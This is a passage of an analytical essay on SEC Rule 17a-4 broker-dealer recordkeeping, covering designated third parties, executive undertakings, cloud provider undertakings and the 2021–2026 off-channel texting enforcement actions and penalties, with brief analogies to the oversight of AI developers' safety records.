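The third-party requirement dates from the SEC staff's decision in 1993 to let firms use optical disks. One manufacturer's equipment could not always read another's disks, so an examiner might have a firm's disk but be unable to read it. FDH's *The Designated Third Party (D3P) Requirement*, a white paper by a former SEC enforcement lawyer, quotes the agency's reasons for the safeguards it proposed that year. The SEC was concerned about firms that had closed, refused to cooperate with an investigation, or failed to index their disks properly. The paper carries the branding of Iron Mountain, which sells third-party services to broker-dealers, so its praise for the requirement deserves some caution, but its history of the rule is more useful.

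In 1997, the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 to require that a third party be able to give regulators a firm's records if the firm does not. The third party can't be the firm's parent company or another affiliate. It signs a standard text promising to give regulators promptly, on reasonable request, the information they consider necessary, and to download records and their audit trails if the firm fails to do so. It also promises to take reasonable steps to provide access to whatever is in the system.

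If the firm fails to download a record, whatever the reason, the third party must do it instead. The regulator has to give the firm reasonable notice first but doesn't need its consent. The text sets no deadline for either the firm or the third party.

Suppose the FINRA examiner asks in 2027 for a broker's messages from March 2026, and the firm ignores her. She tells the firm that she will ask its third party for the messages, waits a reasonable time, and then asks the third party to download them. If the archive contains the customer's email about her 200 shares, the examiner will get it.

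But the firm might instead hand over every message except that one. The examiner would see no failure and have no reason to call the third party. The undertaking works best as a fallback for records that are visibly missing. Its wording gives her little basis for asking the third party to download a second set of records just to check the firm's set.

The arrangement also became less reliable as storage changed. In the 1990s a regulator could give the firm's disk to the third party, which would read it on its own equipment. The old text made the duty to download conditional on someone supplying the disk. Once firms moved to large hard drives on their own premises, there was nothing to hand over, and the third party had to visit the firm or connect to its system remotely. FDH points out that when the SEC accepted such drives in 2003, it did not address what the third party should do if the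 firm had closed or refused to cooperate.

The 2022 text drops the reference to handing over a disk and requires the third party to have access to the firm's system and the ability to provide records from it. A firm determined to hide something could still cancel the third party's login before the examiner called. That would be a further, easily proved violation, but the examiner still wouldn't have the email. A third party with its own copy of the records would be much harder to shut out, but the rule has never required the third party to keep one.

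### No known case of a regulator using one

There seems to be no published case in which a regulator got a firm's records from its designated third party. The closest thing to evidence is a letter that FINRA sent to the SEC about the 2022 amendments. FINRA wrote that if a firm refuses to provide records, it has "the ability to obtain the records directly from the independent third party". The SEC's account of the letter includes no example of FINRA doing this.

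This is hard to interpret. Firms may cooperate because they know the regulator has another route, in which case the requirement works without anyone using it. But refusing an examiner is already a violation, so few firms would probably do it openly even without a third party. FINRA may also have used third parties in examinations it never made public.

FDH calls the requirement "a backup to a backup" and reports that at first, for about ten years, neither the SEC nor the other securities regulators looked at it closely. The SEC apparently relied on the third parties' signed promises and did not test whether they could retrieve any records. Some firms gave the requirement minimal attention because they expected nobody to notice.

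That began to change in 2007, when FINRA's predecessor made firms file the signed undertakings electronically and told them that its examiners were looking at the subject. Examiners started asking for the firm's contract with its third party and for proof that the third party could do what it had promised. The best proof was a report of a test in which the third party had downloaded randomly chosen records. Rule 17a-4 does not itself require such a test, but without one, a signed undertaking does not show that the third party can provide the records.

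### The firm's own executive as an alternative

In November 2021 the SEC proposed to abolish the third party's role and have a senior officer of the firm sign instead. It cited comments from an earlier rulemaking, which called the requirement outdated and said that giving an outsider access to the firm's systems "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The security concern has some merit, because a third party that can log in and download any record at any time gives hackers another way into every customer's account history.

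Companies that sold recordkeeping services objected. NCC Group said that an independent route to the records gives broker-dealers "a clear incentive for full cooperation". The company 17a-4, LLC told the SEC that its clients benefited most from regular meetings where their compliance and technology staff worked out how the firm kept its records. RegEd wanted firms to have the option of using a third party, provided that party also maintained their records.

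These companies stood to lose business, and the argument about meetings is irrelevant to regulators' access, since a firm can hold meetings without a rule. NCC Group's argument is better. Neither side seems to have offered a real case, though. The SEC quoted a warning about leaks but didn't describe one through a designated third party, and the vendors named no firm that had responded to the incentive they described.

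FINRA, which had no service to sell, was also concerned about losing its direct route to the records of a firm that refused to cooperate. The SEC responded by giving examining authorities the same access rights it has. That gave FINRA a clearer right to ask for records, but the right doesn't help much if everyone FINRA can ask works for the firm.

The final rule lets each firm choose between a designated third party and a designated executive officer. The SEC expected some firms to prefer an officer for security reasons and others to prefer a third party, perhaps a company that already stored their records.

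An executive who signs the promise may appoint up to five employees to help. Up to two can be designated officers, who take over if the executive is unable to act, and up to three can be designated specialists, who have the passwords and technical knowledge to retrieve records. The executive remains responsible for keeping the promise.

The SEC's draft would have required the officer to be able to get the records without relying on anyone else at the firm. SIFMA objected that this implied a senior officer who held every password and personally knew of every place where the firm kept records. The SEC agreed that the officer need not hold every password, but said that the officer should have information about every place where records were kept and that the firm should have documents listing them. That list may be the most useful part of the arrangement. Wells Fargo kept using a faulty system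 for more than three years after its staff first noticed the problem, and an officer who had signed for every system might have asked about it sooner.

The deputies can stand in for an executive who is ill or on holiday, but they report to that executive, so they don't solve the problem of one who refuses. The SEC considered requiring a second executive to sign, and acknowledged that a single one might be "unable or unwilling" to obtain the records. It decided against the requirement partly because more executives would have to spend time and take on potential liability, and might want higher pay and insurance.

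An executive is a weak replacement for the third party when a firm has closed or will not cooperate, which are the cases the SEC created the third party for. If a firm refuses to hand over the March 2026 messages, the examiner next asks one of the firm's own managers, who may have taken part in the decision to refuse. If a system breaks down or an old file won't open, though, someone inside the firm will probably fix it faster than an outsider, and an executive with a career to protect may take a personal promise seriously. AI developers could cite the 2022 amendments as a reason to let their own executives vouch for access to safety records, and their critics could cite the 1997 rule as a reason to require a third party.

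The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule Amendments* (2023) confirms that firms could switch from a third party to an executive starting on 3 January 2023. FINRA told firms that wanted to keep their third party to submit newly signed undertakings by 3 May 2023, because the SEC had changed the wording. Every firm with electronic records therefore had a reason to reconsider its choice that spring, but it is uncertain how many dropped their third party.

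### An hour a year

The SEC estimated that each firm would spend one hour arranging the new undertaking and then one hour a year on it, whether an executive or a third party signed it. It valued each hour at $497, the rate for a financial controller. It also estimated that about 3,333 broker-dealers, or 95% of the total, used electronic systems, so the whole industry would spend roughly $1.7 million a year.

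An hour is enough time to read the standard text, check that the named people still work at the firm, and sign, but not to connect to each of a large firm's systems and try to download something. The estimate covers only paperwork, so a careful firm might do far more. Still, it suggests that the SEC expected the undertaking to stay on file unused in most years.

The third party's fee suggests much the same. The SEC estimated it at less than $5,000 a year, which would buy about ten hours of the controller's time. For that money, a specialist who already has the right software might run a few test downloads, but probably couldn't keep up with a large bank whose systems change every month.

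### The end of the escrow option

The 2022 amendments also ended the option of placing file formats and source code in escrow with a third party. Firms themselves must now maintain up-to-date information needed to open their records and provide it promptly on request. The SEC said the change might reduce the cybersecurity risk of leaving such information with a third party, and nobody commented on the proposal.

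Few firms would probably miss the option, because most modern archives can export records in common formats. But with that option gone and an executive allowed to give the undertaking, a broker-dealer with its own servers can now meet all the rule's access requirements without involving anyone outside the firm. The amendments tightened the rule for 19 dealers in security-based swaps, which now need an undertaking and never did before.

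### When an outside company holds the records

Paragraph (i) is twenty years older than the designated third party. In the 1970s many broker-dealers had their books prepared by service bureaus, outside companies that processed data for them. The SEC found that when a firm or its bureau got into financial difficulty, the records were not always available to the firm or the agency. A bureau might, for example, refuse to give up the records because the firm hadn't paid its fees. The SEC responded in 1977 with paragraph (i), which called for a written undertaking from any outside company that prepared or maintained a firm's required records.

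In the traditional undertaking, which still exists, the company storing the records acknowledges that they belong to the broker-dealer and agrees to surrender them promptly when the broker-dealer asks. It also agrees to let the SEC examine them during business hours and to supply "true, correct, complete and current hard copies". This suits paper records in a warehouse, because nobody can read them unless the warehouse company lets them in.

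If a broker-dealer encrypts its files and holds the only key, its cloud company can't read them and so can't give regulators readable copies. Amazon's cloud business, Fidelity and several trade associations raised this problem with the SEC. One of the associations, the Committee of Annuity Insurers, added that some providers refused to accept the liability, so the obstacle was partly commercial.

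The SEC accepted the technical point but noted that a cloud company still has considerable power over the records, because it owns or runs the servers and can block access. In 2022 the SEC introduced an alternative undertaking, which is mostly a promise not to use that power to keep regulators from the records.

A provider may sign the alternative undertaking only if the broker-dealer has "independent access" to its own records. This means that the firm can regularly reach them without any action by the provider, and can use that access to let regulators examine the records and to provide copies. If the firm has to ask the provider to send or decrypt files, it does not have independent access, and the provider must sign the traditional undertaking. The alternative is also unavailable for paper and microfilm, because someone has to go to where they are stored.

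The provider acknowledges that the firm owns the records. It also acknowledges the firm's statements that it is subject to SEC recordkeeping rules, has independent access to the records, and consents to the provider carrying out the undertaking. The firm therefore gives its consent before any dispute with a regulator. The provider then promises to "facilitate within its ability, and not impede or prevent" regulators' lawful efforts to examine, download or transfer the records. The SEC explained that this means giving regulators the technical support the provider would normally give its customer. If an examiner can't connect to the storage, the provider has to help, but it doesn't have to produce copies.

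In the cloud version of the undertaking, the provider makes the same promise to a liquidation trustee, a person appointed under the Securities Investor Protection Act of 1970 to wind up a failed broker-dealer. The trustee needs the firm's account records to work out what each customer owns. The traditional undertaking doesn't mention trustees.

Suppose the broker's firm encrypts its archive, stores it with a cloud company, names one of its executives under paragraph (f), and collapses in June 2027. The cloud company must let the trustee download the archive, including the customer's email, but the trustee can't read it without the key. The executive and the specialists who knew how to get the key may have left by then. The trustee will probably find the key among the firm's systems and documents, but that could take time, and a badly run firm may have lost it. If the firm had named a designated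 third party with its own working access, the trustee could have asked that party for the records instead.

An AI developer could likewise encrypt its safety records so that an outsider could hold them without seeing trade secrets. Regulators would then depend on the developer for the key, unless someone else had a copy.

### Unpaid bills

Cloud storage revived the old worry about unpaid fees. FINRA's staff found that broker-dealers were signing contracts that let a provider delete or discard their records, usually if the firm stopped paying. SEC staff wrote to FINRA about this in 2018. In 2022 the SEC stated that any contract allowing a provider to withhold, delete or discard required records for non-payment is inconsistent with Rule 17a-4.

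If a provider deletes records anyway, the broker-dealer has violated the rule. The provider may be liable too, but only for causing the violation or for aiding and abetting it. The broker-dealer's liability gives it a strong reason to read its storage contract, but this matters less if the firm is bankrupt and has little left to lose. The provider would then be storing records for a customer that can't pay. The SEC forbids the provider to withhold or delete the records for that reason, but the undertakings don't say who should pay for the storage.

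In 2022 the SEC estimated that about 500 broker-dealers used just five cloud providers for their required records. It expected each provider to sign about 102 alternative undertakings, including a few for swap dealers, and to spend an hour on each. Regulators therefore have few companies to deal with when a firm fails, but a provider that interpreted its undertakings narrowly could obstruct access to the records of about a hundred firms.

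### A central store for trading data

The Consolidated Audit Trail puts trading data within regulators' reach in advance, which none of these undertakings does for records, so regulators can follow trading across the whole market without asking each firm. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants to preserve the system, traces it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when nearly $1 trillion of stock market value briefly vanished. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. According to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the cost had more than quadrupled by 2025, and cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for sharing the cost. Critics also worried about the privacy and security of so much data in one place. Hill and Wagner (2026), two members of Congress, listed more limited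 surveillance among the possible remedies in a letter to the SEC's chairman. The SEC has since permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the database, so a regulator who wants a customer's name presumably has to get it from the broker-dealer or another source. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) also allowed the operators to delete data more than three years old. The system currently belongs to 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies. In June SIFMA (2026) urged the SEC to take it over and pay for it, and the SEC (2026) proposal of November would do so with money from Congress. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and firms must keep reporting under the existing rules in the meantime.

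## How did business messages escape the archive, and how were they found?

A designated third party or a cloud company can give regulators only what a broker-dealer's systems contain. From 2018 to 2021, staff at many of Wall Street's largest firms discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, and most of those messages never reached an archive. Regulators call messages like these, sent by a route the firm does not archive, off-channel communications. In December 2021, the SEC and the CFTC fined JPMorgan over them, the first in a long series of such fines.

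### JPMorgan Securities, December 2021

J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase, admitted that from at least January 2018 through November 2020, its employees often discussed securities business on personal devices, using text messages, WhatsApp and personal email accounts. The firm preserved none of these messages, according to the SEC's summary of its order, *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021).

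The firm had policies on business communication, and the CFTC (2021), in a parallel case, called the texts and WhatsApp messages "unapproved communication methods". But managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the policies, also used their own devices to discuss business. The practice was firm-wide, and staff did not hide it from one another. A junior employee whose manager texted about work would have had little reason to think the policies mattered.

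During those years, SEC staff sent the firm subpoenas and voluntary requests in numerous investigations, and the firm frequently responded without searching its employees' personal devices. The firm acknowledged that, as a result, SEC staff received some evidence late and in some instances permanently lost access to it. An SEC enforcement official said the failures had hindered several investigations and forced staff to take extra steps. The damage is hard to measure because the SEC's summary names none of those investigations and nobody can know what the lost messages contained.

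JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. The SEC also announced that it had opened investigations of other firms, and it gave an email address where firms could report their own failures.

### Why the storage rules did not help

If the customer had texted the broker's personal phone to request the sale of 200 shares, the firm's archive would never have received the message. Write-once storage could not have preserved it, and an audit trail would have shown no deletion. When the examiner asked in 2027 for the broker's messages from March 2026, the firm could have searched its whole archive and truthfully told the examiner that it found nothing from this customer. If the examiner had then asked the designated third party, it would have searched the same archive and found nothing either.

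The order ticket would still show that the broker had placed an order, but a ticket with no matching message isn't suspicious, because the customer might have phoned on an unrecorded line.

A text on a phone is also easier to lose for good than a badly stored record. Wells Fargo could move its 13 million misplaced records to a proper system, but a broker who replaces his phone or clears old conversations may accidentally destroy the firm's only copy.

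### The other person's copy

The other party to a text message usually has a copy, which can show that the message is missing from a firm's archive. The CFTC (2022) learned of unarchived business messaging at several institutions while its enforcement staff were investigating particular trades.

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2022) shows the sequence most clearly. CFTC staff investigating some of the bank's trading subpoenaed certain communications. Separately, they learned that an employee was using unapproved methods for business conversations, and they obtained messages from a third party that showed employees doing this. Morgan Stanley had not searched the employee's messages when it answered the subpoena, because they were on a personal device and the method was unapproved. The staff then subpoenaed a trader's personal messages directly, but the trader no longer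 had some of the required records. Months later, in response to more questions, the bank disclosed that its own reviews had found widespread and longstanding use of unapproved channels.

Because the bank had banned texting, it had a reason, though a bad one, not to look for texts. The CFTC's rule expressly covers messages sent by mobile device, and banning texts doesn't exempt them from Rule 17a-4 either.

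The CFTC found much the same at Barclays, which had also left an employee's personal device out of its searches. CFTC staff renewed a request for the bank's policies on unapproved messaging in July 2021. In March 2022 they told the bank again that some of its traders were using personal texts and WhatsApp.

This method finds a message only if the other party kept it and a regulator happens to be investigating something that brings it to light. If two colleagues text each other, the only copies may be on their own phones.

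### Thirty phones at a time

In September 2021, SEC staff started looking for these messages. They asked firms to gather messages from the personal devices of a sample of employees, including investment bankers and traders.

The SEC found that all of the roughly 30 senior people sampled at Goldman Sachs had used off-channel communications (*In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC*, 2022), as had nearly all of about 30 people sampled at Citigroup (*In the Matter of Citigroup Global Markets Inc*, 2022). The CFTC found that 20 of the 23 employees sampled at Cantor Fitzgerald, or 87%, had broken the firm's policy (*In the Matter of Cantor Fitzgerald & Co*, 2022). At Morgan Stanley, it found that the "vast majority" of 30 employees, ranging from analysts to managing directors, had done the same.

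These figures don't show that nine in ten people on Wall Street were texting about work, because the samples were small and leaned towards senior staff, who probably had the most clients to text. The SEC also counted anyone who had engaged in "at least some level" of off-channel communication, so a person with a handful of messages counted as much as one with thousands.

Still, some of the people sampled texted about business often. The head of one trading desk at Goldman texted with more than 90 business contacts. A managing director at Cantor exchanged about 3,000 business messages off-channel, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cantor Fitzgerald & Co* (2022). Over the period from January 2018 to September 2021, that averages about three per working day.

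Each phone also contains other people's messages, so a small sample was enough to show that the practice was widespread at Morgan Stanley. Messages on the 30 phones there showed that over 100 more employees had used unapproved methods of communication.

The firms gathered the sampled messages themselves and could gather only those that still existed. An employee who had deleted his conversations might have appeared to follow the rules, so the samples probably understate the problem.

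The SEC described the Goldman messages as covering investment strategy, client meetings and market commentary, and did not accuse the firm of using them to cheat customers. Most people were probably texting for convenience, since supervisors were doing it openly too. But the surviving messages are only weak evidence against misconduct, because anyone who texted to hide it had a good reason to delete the messages before someone collected the phone. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman at the time, cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example of people committing violations through unofficial channels.

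### Why a ban on texting was no defence

One of the SEC's two charges against each broker-dealer was failure to preserve business communications, a violation of Section 17(a) of the Exchange Act and Rule 17a-4. To prove this charge, the SEC needed to show that employees had exchanged messages about the firm's business and that the firm had not kept them. JPMorgan also violated paragraph (j) of the rule, which requires firms to give the SEC copies of records promptly.

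The SEC called the violations willful, which in this part of securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it deliberately concealed anything.

The other charge was failure to supervise. The SEC treated employees who texted about business as aiding and abetting the firm's recordkeeping violation, and it faulted the firm for not reasonably supervising them with a view to preventing or detecting their misconduct.

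The firms did have policies on business messages. Goldman told employees not to use personal email, chats or texting apps for business, and not to forward work messages to personal devices. It offered approved channels, including some that worked on personal phones, and monitored the messages sent through them. All employees, including supervisors, had to declare every year that they were complying. Citigroup required such declarations biannually.

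A policy like this was not a defense against the charge of failing to preserve records, because the rule requires a firm to keep its business messages. A ban may reduce how many messages employees send outside the archive, but the firm still has to keep any that they do send.

Goldman's written policy counted somewhat in its favor on the supervision charge, but the SEC found that the firm had no system for checking whether supervisors obeyed it and did too little monitoring. The CFTC likewise explains that a firm violates its supervision rule if its supervisory system is inadequate, or if it doesn't run an adequate system diligently. The CFTC doesn't have to prove any other violation, and it can use repeated breaches as evidence that supervision failed.

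The annual declarations show how little a policy can achieve without checks. All of the roughly 30 senior people sampled at Goldman had discussed business off-channel, and many had presumably declared that they were complying. The firm could have tested those declarations by inspecting a few phones, as it later did for the SEC. It could also have looked for bankers with many clients and suspiciously few archived messages.

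Neither agency had banned the apps. According to a law firm's note in the National Law Review, the problem with WhatsApp was that there was no reliable way to record and preserve the messages. A firm could therefore comply by giving its staff a way to text that saved their messages to the archive. Several of the firms had begun changing their technology before they settled.

The settlements required more checking. Goldman had to hire a compliance consultant to review its training and monitoring, judge whether employees would use the new technology, and examine whether the firm had punished senior and junior staff consistently. Goldman paid the consultant and oversaw the work, but it couldn't dismiss the consultant without the approval of SEC staff, who also received the report. The CFTC let Cantor carry out its own review. Both agencies also wanted employees to certify their compliance in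 writing every quarter, although less frequent declarations had already failed.

### How the totals fit together

On 27 September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced penalties of just over $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced $711 million against 11 institutions. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*, both agencies had charged parts of the same 11 financial groups. The SEC's number is higher because it counted each registered company separately. Deutsche Bank's group, for example, accounts for three of the 16 firms, although the three shared one penalty.

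Eight of the groups paid the SEC $125 million each, Jefferies and Nomura paid $50 million each, and Cantor paid $10 million. Bank of America paid the largest CFTC penalty, $100 million. The firms admitted the facts in the SEC's orders, which makes those findings more reliable than the ones in FINRA's 2016 write-once cases, where the twelve firms made no such admission. In the CFTC's cases, Bank of America and Nomura neither admitted nor denied certain findings.

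The firms could also have lost some business because of the orders. FINRA (2024) notes that the SEC's order against Cantor triggered rules that disqualify a firm from taking part in certain securities offerings, including some private sales and crowdfunding. The SEC waived those disqualifications the same day.

Later rounds reached more firms, with smaller penalties. The table lists some of the best-known settlements, along with a much smaller one from 2025.

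| Date | Agency | Who paid | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC | JPMorgan's broker-dealer | $125 million |
| December 2021 | CFTC | Three JPMorgan companies | $75 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 15 broker-dealers and one investment adviser | $1.11 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | Swap dealers and futures firms in the same 11 groups | $711 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 broker-dealers, investment advisers and firms registered as both | $392.75 million |
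| 2025 | CFTC | One BNY Mellon company that introduces customers to futures firms | About $0.5 million |

The August 2024 figures come from the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Hits Dozens of Firms With $390 Million Penalty for Recordkeeping Failures*. Three of those 26 firms had reported their own violations, which is relevant to whether the SEC set its penalties fairly. The 2025 figure is an estimate based on Steptoe's *CFTC Settles First Compliance Related Charges with Swap Dealers*, which describes an earlier $2 million penalty as about four times the size of the 2025 one.

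Published totals for the penalties differ because they cover different agencies and periods. The SEC's September 2022 penalties come to $1.1 billion. Adding the CFTC's brings the total to $1.8 billion, and adding JPMorgan's from December 2021 brings it to $2.0 billion. Compliance Week counts nearly $3.6 billion for both agencies since December 2021. The settlements in the table add up to about $2.4 billion, so roughly $1.2 billion of Compliance Week's total must come from other settlements, including several in 2023.

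The CFTC's own figures also differ slightly. In its summary of enforcement for fiscal year 2022, the CFTC (2022) reports $796 million in penalties against 12 institutions, but the individual amounts in the two announcements it cites add up to $786 million.

The $3.6 billion is too high as a measure of penalties under Rule 17a-4, because at least $786 million of it went to the CFTC for breaches of that agency's own rules, which cover futures and swaps businesses. Some of the companies that paid the CFTC, such as Citibank, are banks rather than broker-dealers. A single unarchived text about a trade could break both SEC and CFTC rules, so a group like Citigroup paid both agencies for much the same conduct.

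The SEC's share also includes investment advisers, which keep records under a different law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In 2022 the only adviser was DWS Investment Management Americas, one of the three Deutsche Bank companies, so almost all of that round concerned broker-dealers. Advisers made up more of the August 2024 round, and some firms were registered as both. The recordkeeping rule for advisers covers listed kinds of messages, such as investment recommendations and orders to trade, while the broker-dealer rule covers everything that relates to the firm's "business as such". The same text message might therefore be a required record at a broker-dealer but not at an adviser.

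## Did the fines change conduct, and were they proportionate?

The SEC defended the fines for off-channel communications by arguing that its investigators need the missing messages. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, called recordkeeping vital to the agency's work as "the cop on the beat" in his *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022). In *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024), which announced another round of settlements, the SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that widespread failures may justify "robust civil penalties", particularly if they compromise a firm's response to subpoenas. The JPMorgan case best supports the SEC's argument, since the firm acknowledged that SEC staff had permanently lost access to some messages.

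Grewal also noted that one firm's failures continued after the first cases in 2021, so the JPMorgan fine had not been enough of a warning. Whether firms had fair warning before 2021 is disputed. The rule already covered texts under the SEC's 2001 guidance, but Choe and Patrone (2026) write in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that for many years the rules effectively applied only to more formal communications. Both accounts may be right, because a firm that judged its risk by past enforcement had little reason to worry about texts until December 2021.

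Most of the off-channel cases did not involve fraud, but in SEC v. Arete Wealth Management, the SEC alleges that brokers at the firm recommended shares in a fraudulent oil and gas offering and used text messages to hide what they were doing. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the recordkeeping charges. The brokers knew that the firm had a policy against texting, and the judge inferred that they also knew the firm would not keep their texts. The SEC has not yet proved its allegations, and the judge rejected a separate theory that hiding conduct off-channel amounted to securities fraud. The judge quoted one text exchange in the opinion, so at least some of the texts survived.

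### The dissent over Qatalyst

Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco broker-dealer, had tried harder than most firms to keep its staff's messages. The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) describes the firm's rules against unapproved messaging, which dated back to 2008. In 2017 the firm gave its staff a texting tool that saved their messages, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a company phone. It reviewed random samples of messages on approved channels, and between 2012 and 2023 it censured or fined at least 17 people for breaking the rules. Even so, since at least 2021, several employees, including senior leaders, had sent texts about business that the firm did not save.

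The SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst but censured it and found that it had failed to supervise its staff. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the agency's two Republican commissioners at the time, dissented. Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes much of their statement. They objected to a sentence in the order that faulted Qatalyst for not monitoring enough to ensure that staff were "always" following its procedures. They argued that this "equates reasonableness with perfection" and could expose even a well-meaning firm to one enforcement case after another.

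The order also contains a milder standard, under which Qatalyst should have had a system "reasonably expected to determine" whether its staff were complying. Random samples of approved channels could not do that, because they miss messages sent elsewhere. But the order doesn't say what monitoring would have been enough. Inspecting employees' own phones is the obvious option, but the commissioners pointed out that this can intrude on employees' privacy.

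Their objection is therefore strong against the supervision charge, which is supposed to depend on what is reasonable. It is weaker against the charge of failing to keep records, which depends only on whether required messages are missing. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* proposes changing that too, with a safe harbor for firms that have reasonable policies and procedures. That would presumably protect a firm like Qatalyst, but Goldman Sachs also had sensible written policies, which its senior staff ignored. A safe harbor would need to require firms to check that staff follow the policies.

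Peirce and Uyeda also asked whether the rules should stop covering texts that have replaced spoken conversation. Rule 17a-4 treats texts and calls differently, since most broker-dealers don't have to record telephone calls. But a customer who texts her broker to sell 200 shares might once have phoned, and an examiner would want to see that text. An exemption for casual messages would have to depend on each message's content, and a firm might find it easier to archive everything than to sort the messages.

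### Were the penalties too large?

In late 2023 Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing" because the SEC had identified no harm to investors (Jarvis, 2023, *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*). SIFMA likewise says that more than 90 settlements, worth over $2.2 billion, were for technical violations.

The lack of proven harm is a poor reason for having no penalty. If the SEC could fine a firm only after showing that customers had lost money, a firm would benefit from losing the messages that could prove it. But this doesn't establish how large a fine should be, and the SEC's settlements give little guidance. In September 2024 the penalties ranged from $325,000 for Focused Wealth Management to $35 million for the brokerage firm Stifel. The SEC didn't explain in its announcement how it set these amounts, though the size of the firms probably accounts for much of the difference.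 Most of the groups fined in 2022 had paid the SEC the same amount, which seems more like a standard rate than a penalty based on each group's conduct.

CFTC Commissioner Pham also dissented, objecting in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action* (2024) to a settlement with Piper Sandler Hedging Services. She argued that the CFTC had no evidence that anyone had broken its recordkeeping rules and was piggybacking on the SEC's investigation. If she was right, the CFTC had no basis for imposing a penalty in that case, whatever its size.

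Firms also complained that later settlements had easier terms. Sixteen firms asked the SEC to relax the compliance and reporting duties in their settlements, and it refused on 14 April 2025, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off‑Channel Communications*. The SEC cited its interest in keeping settlements final. Peirce dissented, questioning whether the settlements were fair.

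Apex Clearing, one of the sixteen, took the SEC to court, arguing that the agency had imposed less burdensome terms on other firms for similar conduct (Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit ruled against Apex in August 2026 (*Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). The judges accepted that Apex's settlement was stricter than later ones, but found that this inequality alone did not make the SEC's refusal to modify it arbitrary (Mealey's *5th Circuit Finds SEC's Denial Of Settlement Modification Not Arbitrary*, 2026). The SEC had thus eased its terms for later firms but not for earlier ones, which is legal but might encourage firms to delay settling.

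### Did staff stop texting?

The fines led firms to change their procedures. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC FY 2024 Enforcement Results* describes "waves of compliance reviews" at firms that hoped to avoid the next round. Ten of the twelve firms in the September 2024 settlements agreed to hire consultants to review their procedures, as Goldman had in 2022. Qatalyst investigated itself, disciplined the people involved, bought new surveillance technology and copied the missing messages into its records.

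Not all of this is due to the fines, because Qatalyst introduced archived texting and company phones before the JPMorgan case.

These accounts come from a law firm and from settlements. They are anecdotal, and none measures whether people sent fewer business messages off-channel. Sampling phones at the same firms before and after the fines would give better evidence. The SEC's samples from Goldman and Citigroup could be the baseline if somebody repeated them. The smaller penalties in later rounds don't show that conduct improved, because the firms were often smaller and some had reported themselves.

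The SEC wrote that only a "small number" of Qatalyst's people had used off-channel communications. Goldman also offered approved ways to message from a personal phone, so the technology alone doesn't explain the difference between the firms, but Qatalyst's record of disciplining people at all levels might. The two firms are hard to compare, though, because Qatalyst chose its own sample and the SEC's order doesn't give the sample's size.

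### Does credit for self-reporting bring violations to light?

Qatalyst contacted the SEC in March 2024, paid nothing and didn't have to hire a consultant. Two other firms in the same round, Canaccord Genuity and Regions Securities, reported themselves and paid $1.25 million and $750,000, which the SEC said was significantly less than they would otherwise have paid. Atom Investors, an investment adviser, had settled a self-reported case the day before, according to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024). Including the three from August 2024, at least seven of the 39 firms in these settlements had reported themselves.

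All seven firms that reported themselves did so before the SEC announced Qatalyst's zero penalty, so that outcome can't have persuaded them. Qatalyst itself didn't know it would pay nothing, and according to the SEC's order, the firm began its internal investigation in response to the recent enforcement actions. The threat of a fine seems to have mattered at least as much as the hope of credit. Qatalyst still took more than two years to come forward after the SEC first invited firms to report their own failures.

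A fair test would be whether more firms came forward after September 2024, once they knew they might pay no penalty. But the SEC announced its last major round of settlements only four months later, which left little time to find out.

Self-reporting also has drawbacks for a firm even when the penalty is zero. Qatalyst had to admit the facts and accept a censure and an order not to break the rules again. The SEC can ask to reopen the case and seek a penalty if it learns that Qatalyst knowingly gave it false information. A firm would accept these terms to avoid a $35 million fine, but probably not if it expected the SEC to take no action against it. Similarly, if an agency offered AI developers credit for reporting gaps in their safety records, they would probably not come forward unless the agency could find some of the gaps itself.

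### The SEC changes course

In January 2025, shortly before Gensler stepped down, the SEC announced a final set of off-channel settlements, with penalties from $600,000 to $12 million. Choe and Patrone report that, as of March 2026, it had brought no similar cases since. The new chairman, Paul Atkins, said of the earlier cases, "That's not how a regulator should have acted." At a SIFMA conference in March 2026, he acknowledged the industry's efforts to comply and called for a more practical approach, according to Mondaq. That same month, Uyeda said the SEC would no longer prioritize stand-alone off-channel cases (Compliance Week, 2026).

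"Stand-alone" matters here because the SEC has kept its case against Arete, where it alleges fraud as well as missing records. It kept the recordkeeping charge when it amended its complaint in April 2025, even though that is the only charge against the broker-dealer itself.

FINRA has also continued to enforce the rule. Choe and Patrone note that in January 2026 it fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over off-channel communications. Regions paid the SEC the same amount in 2024. Broker-dealers therefore still have some reason to worry about off-channel messages on their staff's phones, though much less than in 2022.

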